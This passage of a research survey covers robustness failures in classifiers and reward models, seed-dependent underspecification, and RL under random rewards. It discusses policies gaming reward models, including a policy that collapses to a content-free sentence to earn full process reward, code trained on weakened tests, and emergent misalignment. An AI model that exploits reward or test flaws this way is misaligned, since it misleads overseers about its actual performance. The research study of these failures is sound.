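Most classification networks discard information about an image as they process it, so the image can't be recovered exactly from the output. For a 2018 paper, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which turns an image of d numbers into d other numbers. The first 1,000 are its logits, one for each class in the ImageNet collection of photographs, and they alone determine which class the network picks. The network misclassified 29.5% of the test photographs, about the same as the established networks VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet18 (30.4%).

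They then took the logits from one photograph and the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network backward. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. They could pair almost any image content with any set of outputs this way. ResNet152, an ordinary network, can't run backward, so they adjusted images step by step until its logits nearly matched those of a different picture, and found the same failure.

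Counting explains part of this result. A 224 by 224 color image has 150,528 numbers, so 1,000 logits can't identify it, and many images must share the same logits. The discovery was that these images showed recognizably different things, rather than noise or slight variants of one another, which means that the logits hold only a small part of the information people use to tell the classes apart. The network still contained the rest. In a version trained on handwritten digits, a second classifier that used only the ignored numbers identified the digits better than the network's own logits did.

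Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for giving the right label a high probability. Once some of the evidence is enough to predict the label, this objective does little to make the network use the rest. To test this, they added one pixel to each training image of a digit, whose position indicated the label. A standard network made no errors on the training images but misread 73.8% of test images that lacked the pixel. The invertible network misread 57.1%. Its error fell to 34.7% when they also trained it to keep information about the digit out of the ignored numbers, so that a second classifier couldn't find any there.

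### Training that made classifiers miss real changes

The standard defense against sensitivity errors is adversarial training. For each training image, an algorithm searches for the most damaging change within a distance ε, and the classifier learns to give the changed image its original label. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this can make invariance errors worse. They used MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision task on which such defenses worked well against sizable changes.

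Their automated attack took an image of a digit, searched slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits for the closest match, and changed the original to look more like that match. One author also edited images by hand. Both methods could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty people then labeled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. At least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones.

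One defense came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test images, no change within that limit could alter a correct label. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the wrong property, because the model must keep its old label even when the picture now shows a different digit. The model's labels matched the human labelers' on about 60% of the automated images (the paper gives both 60% and 63%) and on 12% of the hand-made ones, where random guessing would achieve 10%. The model kept the original label on 96% of the automated images. Both agreement figures mostly reflect how often each attack changed the digit people saw.

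A comparison with an undefended classifier is therefore better evidence for the trade-off. The comparison uses only images that people labeled as a different digit from the original.

| Permitted change | Undefended model agrees with people | Five defended models agree with people |
|---|---|---|
| A limited number of pixels | 80% | 27–58% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0–19% |
| Each pixel by up to 0.4 | 51% | 8–27% |

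The undefended model missed many real changes, and every defended model missed more. Agreement also fell as Tramèr and colleagues trained models against larger changes. Ordinary test scores didn't reveal the problem because MNIST's digits are tidy and centered, and hardly any of its images are close to a different digit. On such data, even a crude feature can predict the label. For example, the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8, and noise barely changes it.

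### Why the distance measure forces a choice

A defense of this kind needs a measure of how far apart two inputs are. Tramèr and colleagues call a measure aligned with human judgment if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Simple measures fail this test. In one of their examples, the distance between two images is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by a distance of 19, but random noise that changes it by the same distance is invisible.

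Suppose a developer makes a classifier ignore all changes up to a distance ε. If ε is 19 or more, the classifier must call the pineapple a goldfinch. If ε is less than 19, the defense doesn't cover the invisible noise, which may still cause an error. No value of ε avoids both problems. In the extreme, as Jacobsen and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper, a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust to meaningless changes but misses all meaningful ones.

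A better distance measure would help, but finding a perfectly aligned one is as hard as the original task. With such a measure and one labeled example of each class, anyone could classify a new input perfectly by finding the nearest example.

The same problem arises in text. "Take two tablets a day" and "Take ten tablets a day" differ by one word, while "Your daily dose is two tablets" shares only two words with the first sentence and means the same. A scorer that ignored every one-word change would miss a dangerous error and could still score paraphrases differently. Training a reward model to ignore paraphrase therefore requires a test of whether two texts mean the same thing.

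The trade-off comes from defining robustness by distance alone. It isn't inevitable for a classifier, since people notice the pineapple and ignore the noise. Tramèr and colleagues also trained models on slightly rotated and shifted digits, changes that people regard as harmless. These models agreed with people more often, but the ones trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended model.

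*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) divides sensitivity-based examples into those that manipulate patterns in the data and those that exploit quirks of one model. Flips, crops and small rotations restored the correct verdict about 86% of the time when the attack avoided data patterns, whereas examples from a standard attack kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. If standard attacks work through patterns that help predict the class, a model trained to ignore those patterns loses real evidence, which may be one source of the trade-off. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) extends the idea beyond robustness. It describes fairness as invariance to attributes such as a person's sex, and privacy as invariance to the presence of one person's data in the training set, and argues that these demands can conflict.

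### Do reward models notice the question?

A reward model makes an error when a change makes an answer better or worse but barely affects its score. The simplest test is to change the question and keep the answer. Xu and colleagues found that the mathematics reward models they examined chose solutions almost as well without the problem as with it. This isn't necessarily a fault, because all the candidates were attempts at the same problem, and a solution usually repeats enough of the problem for a reader to follow it.

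Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, designed a test that a reward model can pass only by taking the question into account. They paired questions that look alike but need different answers, such as one about the primary colors in subtractive color models and one about additive models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained separately on each of four kinds of task, scored the right answer above the answer to the other question 53.6% of the time. When the answer stayed the same and the question changed, it scored the answer higher with the right question 49.4% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and people got about 82% on both. The same trained models ranked ordinary pairs of answers correctly 75.6% of the time, so the standard test had missed this weakness.

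The result for changed questions is the weaker evidence, because training never asked the reward model to compare scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, explain why. Take any reward model r and add a number c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Adding a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and Bradley–Terry training uses only that difference. Training therefore doesn't determine c(x), and the same answer's scores for two different prompts may differ by any amount.

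Whether this freedom does harm depends on how developers use the scores. GRPO subtracts the average reward for each prompt, so c(x) cancels. But a developer who wants to keep the best 30% of answers from a large collection has to compare scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a reward model with 1.7 billion parameters, one of which also had to match the average human rating for each prompt. The version without this requirement ranked answers to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs compared with 75.3%). But when each version selected 30% of a pool, the answers chosen by the version without the requirement had human ratings 0.12 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer who relied on a benchmark that compares answers only within prompts would have chosen the worse model for this job.

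Their study also indicates that current reward models' scores depend on the question. The researchers scored each answer under its own prompt and under four others chosen at random. For six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the right prompt gave the highest score 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A wrong prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average. When a stock reply replaced the answer, the right prompt scored highest no more often than chance, so the models were matching answers to prompts rather than favoring certain prompts.

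A random prompt is easier to rule out than a similar one. For one of the strongest reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the average drop was 3.2 standard deviations with random prompts and 2.2 with prompts on a related task. Shen and colleagues' findings may therefore reflect both a harder test and older models.

Training can also tie a reward model's scores more closely to the prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the answer alone, and used its error as an extra signal when training a reward model. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder alone couldn't tell which of two answers people preferred, so it seems to measure an answer's relevance to the prompt rather than its quality. The signal can also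 mislead, because a proper refusal of a dangerous request looks off-topic. Lu and colleagues switch it off when it strongly favors the rejected answer.

### Do they notice a changed answer?

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two process reward models, which score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. They edited solutions in some ways that preserved the meaning and in others that should have lowered the score. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for seven of their eight edits.

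| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a step | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add needless words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorten the wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Remove the problem | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the problem | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

For the eighth edit, a swap with an unrelated problem, the paper's text and its table disagree about which model reacted more.

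Both models ignored wording, as they should. Skywork also largely ignored false assumptions. Qwen's average combines two different reactions, a drop of almost a full point for many solutions and almost no drop for others. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that such models detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for Qwen, which usually penalized changed numbers and false assumptions heavily. Some inserted assumptions may also do little damage, as in one example that adds that two numbers are both greater than 20 and then continues the calculation as before.

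Errors are harder to notice when the final answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested four models that judge reasoning, three of them process reward models. The four models graded flawed solutions correctly 69.5% to 93.8% of the time when the answer was also wrong, but only 41.6% to 67.8% of the time when it was right. When the answer was right, they caught 74% to 91% of circular arguments but only 18% to 49% of cases where part of the reasoning was missing. Even models built to check steps, then, often fail to distinguish a complete solution from one with a gap.

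### What an optimizer gains from each kind of error

These tests show that reward models overlook errors, but not that training produces more of those errors, so the analogy with classifiers is weaker here. Suppose a reward model gives a proof 1.0, but gives the same proof 1.1 if it opens with "Clearly". This is a sensitivity error, and a policy can raise its reward by adding the word. With an exact KL penalty at β = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the second version relative to the first by e², or about 7.4. Now suppose the model gives 1.0 both to a sound proof and to one with a gap. Training then leaves the odds of the flawed proof relative to the sound one unchanged.

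In the classifier studies, researchers searched for inputs that the model would miss. Reward training searches only for higher scores, so an error that the reward function ignores has to enter the policy's output some other way.

An attacker could introduce errors that the scorer doesn't detect. For example, a supplier who is paid for each training solution the scorer accepts could leave out the hard steps. A limit on length could also favor outputs that skip a step the scorer doesn't check. Errors can also spread by chance, because neutral drift is as likely to favor a flawed output as a sound one with the same score.

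The starting model's habits may be the most likely source of flawed reasoning behind right answers. Training that preserves the proportions among right answers also preserves the share that rest on flawed reasoning. If that share is a quarter, and training with a checker that evaluates only the answer raises accuracy from 20% to 100%, right answers with flawed reasoning go from 5% to 25% of all outputs.

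How often a starting model is right for bad reasons depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that language models rarely reach a right answer in mathematics through invalid reasoning, but that the same kind of model often gives a flawed explanation for a right verdict when it judges which of two responses is better. The number of possible answers accounts for much of this difference. If a model reasons soundly 60% of the time, is always right when it does, and otherwise guesses, then a quarter of its right answers are lucky guesses when there are two options, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when there are 1,000 equally likely options. Rewarding only the final answer is therefore riskier when training a judge than when training a model to solve mathematics problems.

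Tiwari and colleagues also trained a small language model with GRPO on competition problems, using scores from process reward models as the reward. With a Skywork model of 1.5 billion parameters, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. On new problems, the trained model's solutions scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.25 before training. Rephrasing them without changing the mathematics lowered the score to 0.47, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. Optimization thus exposed a sensitivity error in a family of reward models whose scores had seemed unaffected by wording. However, the earlier test used a larger Skywork model and ordinary solutions, so the difference in model size may partly explain the contrast.

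With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A solution's reward was the score of its worst step, and a sentence without any mathematics contains no wrong step. The reward hid the collapse because the scorer didn't distinguish an empty answer from a correct one, but that didn't cause the collapse by itself. The policy gained reward because the empty answer scored higher than its flawed attempts. A correct solution might have scored just as high, but the policy could hardly ever write one.

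Shen and colleagues provide a more direct test of whether an overlooked error spreads. They trained two policies on Stack Exchange questions, one with a standard reward model and the other with a reward model that had also been trained on their paired questions. If a policy drifted wherever its reward model failed to detect errors, the first should have given more answers that didn't fit the question. But human raters found the two policies' answers about equally relevant, at 92.4% and 92.2%. The starting model already wrote relevant answers, and a KL penalty helped keep the policies close to it.

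The better reward model raised usefulness from 50.9% to 57.8%. Some of that gain may come from avoiding errors that the standard reward model let through, since an answer about additive colors to a question about subtractive ones would probably count as relevant but not useful.

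## The case that the outcome is arbitrary: underspecification

Each view so far gives a rule for what happens to behavior that a reward ignores. On another view, there is often no such rule, because incidental details of a training run settle the outcome. One such detail is the random seed, a number that software uses to generate the random parts of a run, including the network's initial weights, the order of the training examples and, in reinforcement learning, the outputs sampled from the policy.

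### Many models with the same score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller, et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that predict about equally well on held-out data (examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training). These models may still behave differently on other data. If the procedure selects models only by held-out performance, its choice among them is arbitrary.

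Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, each infected person at first infects b others per day and stays infectious for d days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

b − 1/d

Early case counts determine only this rate. A disease with b = 0.3 and d = 10 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with b = 0.7 and d = 2. But each infected person at first infects b × d others in total, which is 3 for the first disease and 1.4 for the second. Without intervention, the first epidemic peaks with 30% of the population infected at once and the second with less than 5%. A program that fits b and d to the early counts can return either pair. D'Amour and colleagues show that the result depends on the value of d where the program starts its search.

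The paper distinguishes underspecification from a structural conflict, in which the best-scoring model has to use a misleading clue. For example, one skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. If the marks help predict cancer in the training data, every well-trained model should use them, so every run has the same flaw. In an underspecified case, a model without the flaw would score just as well, but only some runs produce one. Repeating the training with new seeds can therefore help tell the two problems apart.

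### Fifty image classifiers and a hundred language models

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 fine-tuned versions of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, using different seeds and initial weights. They then tested both groups on distorted photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings. These are stress tests, which check for a specific behavior that the ordinary test set doesn't measure. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between networks.

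| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated ones. The test set contains 50,000 photographs, so if a network's errors were independent from one photograph to the next, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points. The actual standard deviation was 2.4 points, so some of the networks are systematically better at recognizing pixelated images, and these couldn't be identified from their accuracy on ordinary photographs. BiT's extra data raised accuracy on every test but didn't remove the variation.

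The language experiment used 100 models, made by pretraining BERT five times and fine-tuning each version 20 times, with different random seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. The models did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's. In the stress test, each model rated how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. If a model ignored gender stereotypes, the difference between the two ratings would be unrelated to the share of women in each profession. Instead, the correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seeds, and was only weakly related to performance on the ordinary test. A model could therefore do well on this task without relying heavily on the stereotypes, but the training procedure did not ensure this.

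### Reward models that agree until a policy optimizes them

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found the same problem in reward models. They pretrained a language model five times from scratch, changing only the seed, and turned each version into a reward model five times. They repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes. The 25 reward models for summaries of Reddit posts at the largest size, 3 billion parameters, picked the human-preferred summary from held-out pairs 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

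However, when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time. Some of these outputs may have been nearly equal in quality. But when a reward model scored the top output of a model from another pretraining run, it also gave that output a much lower score than the other model had. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy on one of the reward models, different reward models' rankings of its outputs became less similar, especially with a weak KL penalty. Optimization had moved the policy toward outputs that the preference data didn't cover, where the reward models agreed less.

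*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports similar disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same data. For the median response, the standard deviation of the reward across the ten models was above 1.7 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of that size between two responses means odds of more than 5 to 1 in favor of the higher-scoring one. Preference training doesn't fix the overall level of a prompt's scores, so some of the disagreement could be harmless, but constant offsets between the models didn't explain all of it.

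An obvious remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues used five. They had a larger reward model compare the starting policy's own output with the best of several summaries, as chosen by a single reward model or an ensemble. On average, the larger model preferred the chosen summary 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run, and 90% for an ensemble with five different pretraining runs. When policies were trained against ensembles, it was also less common for the larger model's score to fall while the training reward rose.

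Ensembles don't help with errors that their members share. Suppose each score is the true reward plus a shared error and an independent one. Averaging five scores divides the variance of the independent error by five but leaves the shared error unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for the members' average reward, even if that average is biased.

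The experiments contained several such errors. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers were lists. After training on the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, and the same happened with three of the ensemble's five members individually. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Reward models trained from different seeds rewarded the same features, some of which the data barely supported, so agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a reward model is right.

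### How a small error permits a bad policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* summarizes proofs by Lukas and five co-authors about when a reward model with a low average error can still lead to a bad policy. They measure how bad a policy is by its regret, which is 0 for the best policy under the true reward and 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model whose average error on it is at most ε leads to an optimal policy with regret below a chosen limit.

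Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the true reward is 1 for a refusal and 0 for instructions. In the training data, one answer in a thousand gives the instructions with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the rest are refusals. A reward model gives the emoji answers 1.1 and scores every other answer correctly. Its average error on the training data is only 0.0011, but the policy that maximizes its score always gives the instructions with emojis, so that policy's regret is 1.

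This failure is possible whenever some policy has high regret and its outputs make up less than about ε of the training data. A small enough ε rules it out if the data give every possible output some probability, but the required ε shrinks with the probability of the rarest output. If the emoji style made up a billionth of the data, ruling out the failure would require an average error of about a billionth. If there are more than 1/ε high-regret policies with no outputs in common, no data distribution is safe, because at least one of them must account for less than ε of the data.

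A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the starting policy has the same proportions as the data and β is 0.1. If the reward model gives the odd answers about 1.69, the best policy produces them half the time, because their 0.69 advantage in score multiplies their odds by exp(0.69/0.1), or roughly 1,000, which offsets their rarity. The average error is then 0.0017. A style that starts at one in a million has to score about 2.38 to reach the same share, but the average error falls to 0.0000024. The rarer the bad answer, the larger the error required and the less that error affects the average. The corresponding theorem assumes that the starting policy gives every output some probability and that, for every prompt, at least one bad output is unlikely enough.

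These are worst-case results, so they show that such a reward model can exist but don't estimate how often training produces one. Lukas suggests that the theorem with the KL penalty answers this concern for the standard method of learning from human preferences. But the theorem still allows any reward model that predicts people's choices well enough, including ones a real network might never learn.

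### Policies with the same reward

A reward underspecifies a policy in the same way. Two training runs can produce policies that earn the same expected reward but divide probability differently within each level set. The reward also doesn't directly constrain the policy on prompts that never occur in training.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) studied agents that learn to reach an object in a maze. If the object always has the same color and shape, an agent can earn the full reward by following either feature. Which one it follows becomes clear only in a later maze where the color and shape belong to different objects. After training more than 1,000 agents, they concluded that the agents detected the object through a particular color channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Retraining with only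 a new random seed could change which object an agent preferred.

Mendi and Bent (2026) give an example in *Why2Speak*. Their language model follows a group conversation, writes out its reasoning and decides whether to speak or stay silent. They measured how much the decision depended on the reasoning by replacing all of it with neutral filler or cutting it off halfway. In the starting model, the filler changed 40.3% of decisions and the cut changed 27.7%. The 12.6-point gap indicates that the first half of the reasoning influenced the decision.

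They then trained the model three times with a reward for correct decisions only. The gap was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. Each result was statistically significant on its own, so a researcher with a single run could have drawn a confident conclusion in either direction. With an added reward for depending on the reasoning, the gaps were 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points. This narrower spread would be expected if the added reward determined something the first reward had left open, but three runs are too few to establish this. Neither reward made the decisions noticeably better or worse than the starting model's.

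*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also warns against relying on single runs. When its researchers repeated one training recipe with new seeds, the variation between runs was about twice as large as the error margin they would usually have quoted.

### Do most runs end up in the same place?

The main reply to this view is that networks have an inductive bias, meaning their architecture and training algorithm make some solutions much easier to reach than others. Most runs should therefore find similar solutions, even if the training criteria permit many others.

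On ordinary test data, the reply is largely right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained one image classifier 60,000 times. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points of accuracy on the test set. But when Jordan split the test set in two, the runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Most of the variation came from the limited size of the test set, and the standard deviation of the networks' underlying accuracy was only about 0.03 points. This stability disappeared when the test images came from a different source than the training images, the situation that stress tests imitate.

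Models with similar average accuracy can also disagree on individual cases. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy was consistent across seeds in all but two runs, but on individual multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares next-word probabilities in the same family of models. During training, models that differed only in seed first became more alike, then diverged as they began to use context. The larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did. Predictions of common words ended up similar across seeds, while predictions of rare words differed more than before training.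 This suggests that seeds matter less in larger models and where training data are plentiful, though the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters.

Several recent experiments with reinforcement learning support the reply more directly, because they measured qualities that the reward ignored and used three seeds each.

- *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) trained a mathematics model with GRPO. A measure of how many different approaches its solutions covered fell from 2.30 to 1.71, with a standard deviation of 0.09 between runs.
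- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for code that passed a weakened set of tests. The rate of failures from exceeding resource limits was 17.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.
- *Contextual Candour* (2026) removed a penalty for leaking sensitive information from its reward. A disclosure score fell from 90.5% to 64.6%, and its standard deviation between runs fell from 1.8 points to 0.3.

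In each case, however, something probably pushed the ignored quality in one direction. Training tends to concentrate on fewer approaches, slow code is often easier to write than fast code, and revealing more can make an answer more useful. The views in earlier sections already predict that runs will agree under such pressure, and seeds should matter most when there is none.

Even then, the outcome may be predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in mazes, then recorded which object they chose from pairs that the reward had never ranked. Each agent's choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. This consistency alone doesn't show that another seed would produce the same preferences, but a simple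 model also predicted the choices well from the agents' training history alone, so chance can't have determined most of them. Shape usually mattered more than color, and agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second. Together with the arbitrary color channels that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found, this suggests that inductive bias determines the choice when one feature is much easier to learn, and the seed determines it when several are about equally easy.

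Often the direction of a change is predictable but its size isn't. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned four models with five seeds each, and harmful behavior increased every time, but by varying amounts. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) used three seeds for each of five training methods. The runs amplified the political leaning of unbalanced training data in the same general way, although answers and rewards could differ between seeds.

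The evidence is more divided on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found it consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. It also appeared late in training, when performance on the narrow task had nearly stopped changing. By contrast, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules to look for a model that fit the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

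Three seeds are also weak evidence that runs agree. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. If one run in five turned out very differently, three seeds would include no such run about half the time. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports splits like this in small models that learned addition and then had to add longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one good at this and one poor, so hardly any model performed near the average.

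### What differences between seeds would show

The competing views predict different results when several runs reach the same reward. With an exact KL penalty, every run should keep the starting model's proportions among equally rewarded answers. If training systematically favors the likelier answer, every run should settle on that answer. If the ignored quality trades off against reward, it should fall in every run. Underspecification predicts that the runs will differ in what the reward ignores. Neutral drift also predicts differences, but these come from sampling noise and should shrink as batches grow, whereas different initial weights could separate runs even with very large batches.

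To test this, researchers need to compare runs with equal reward and rule out measurement noise. They could adapt the method Jordan used for accuracy by measuring the ignored behavior on two separate sets of prompts. If the runs that rank high on one set also rank high on the other, the differences between them are real.

Underspecification also implies that developers can correct a quality the reward ignores without losing reward, provided that some of the models with equal reward already have the quality they want. D'Amour and colleagues found an example in a system that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Fifteen versions, which differed in seed or in one network component, scored similarly on ordinary data but relied to different degrees on the time of day and on which blood tests staff had ordered. Both partly reflect hospital routine rather than the patient's health.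 A version trained without the time information scored as well as the original on ordinary data.

Developers can make such a correction by adding a requirement to the training, or by training several models and keeping one that passes a suitable stress test. D'Amour and colleagues point out that averaging all the tied models isn't guaranteed to work as well, because the average includes the flawed models.

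## Does behavior move when the reward carries no information?

Most rewards depend on some features of an output and ignore others. When an ignored feature changes during training, it's hard to tell whether it changed by itself or along with a feature that was rewarded. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by giving every output the same score or assigning scores at random, so that the reward carries no information. If behavior still changes in a consistent direction, the cause must be the algorithm or the model.

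### What theory predicts

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, samples an output y and changes the network's weights to make y more likely, in proportion to its reward. If every output earns the same reward c, the average update is

Σ_y π(y) × c × ∇log π(y) = c × Σ_y ∇π(y) = c × ∇1 = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The first step holds because π(y) ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y), and the second because the probabilities always add up to one.

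Individual updates aren't zero, however. Suppose a softmax policy produces A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, both earn a reward of 1, and the step size is 0.1. Sampling A raises the log of the ratio of A to B by 0.02, and sampling B lowers it by 0.18. On average, nine steps in ten sharpen the distribution slightly, and one flattens it by nine times as much.

Under GRPO, a constant reward makes every advantage zero, so the policy doesn't change. Random rewards do cause updates, because if a coin toss decides each reward, all 16 responses in a group get the same reward only about once in 33,000 groups. But each response is as likely to have a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates average to zero. The policy should wander in no particular direction, as in neutral drift.

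### Constant rewards in machine translation

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) took 10,000 next-word distributions from a translation model and applied one REINFORCE step to each, with a constant reward of 1. The most likely words usually gained probability, and the average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85. When they trained a full translation system on BLEU, its entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, while its BLEU score rose only from 30.31 to 30.73. A constant reward improved BLEU by a similar amount. They suspected that sharper distributions, rather than the reward, produced the gains others had credited to reinforcement learning.

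Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison in two settings. When a translation model continued training on the texts it had already learned from, a constant reward barely changed its BLEU score, from 34.12 to 34.13. A reward based on BLEU, with the average reward subtracted, raised the score to 34.40. Even this gain was small, which may explain why a constant reward had seemed to do as well.

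The difference between sharpening and improvement is clearer in the second setting, where the translator moved to a new collection. The constant reward raised the average probability of the most likely word by 115%, compared with 89% for a BLEU reward. But with the constant reward, translations got worse at the usual learning rate, and BLEU rose by only 0.09 at a tenth of that rate. The BLEU reward raised the score from 20.35 to 22.62, or to 24.53 when the average reward was subtracted.

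There is therefore good evidence for the sharpening but not for the improvement. Sharpening alone also gives little reason to expect better translations. If the most likely word at each point only becomes more likely, a translation model that always picks that word writes the same text as before.

### A gain of 21 points from coin tosses

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found a much larger effect. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model, using GRPO without a KL penalty, and a coin toss decided the reward for each response. Accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

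Most responses in a rewarded group may be right, but this can't explain the gain, because most of the punished responses are then right too. Theory also predicts that such a reward teaches nothing. If a checker accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at a rate ρ⁻, it scales the useful signal by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

as Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, explain. A coin toss makes both kinds of error half the time, so J is zero. They cite experiments on code generation in which models learned nothing at J = 0.

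Shao and colleagues found that random rewards produced little or no gain in Llama and OLMo2 models, and some of these models got worse. A smaller version of the Qwen mathematics model improved only after about 100 steps.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also changed how it reasoned. Before training, 65% of its responses contained Python code, which it could not run, so it guessed the output. Responses with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, or roughly half the observed gain. When Shao and colleagues made the original model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose to 64.4% without further training.

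Training therefore changed a behavior that the reward ignored, and the change happened to help. The shift toward code and the rise in accuracy may need separate explanations, since a reward assigned by coin toss favors neither.

### Clipping and the most likely tokens

The explanation that Shao and colleagues propose depends on a safeguard in GRPO. To save computation, the algorithm samples a large batch of responses and then makes several updates from it. In their runs, each batch contained 1,024 responses and each update used 128 of them. After the first update, the policy differs from the one that wrote the responses. GRPO measures the difference for each token by the ratio ρ between its new and old probabilities, and maximizes

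min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

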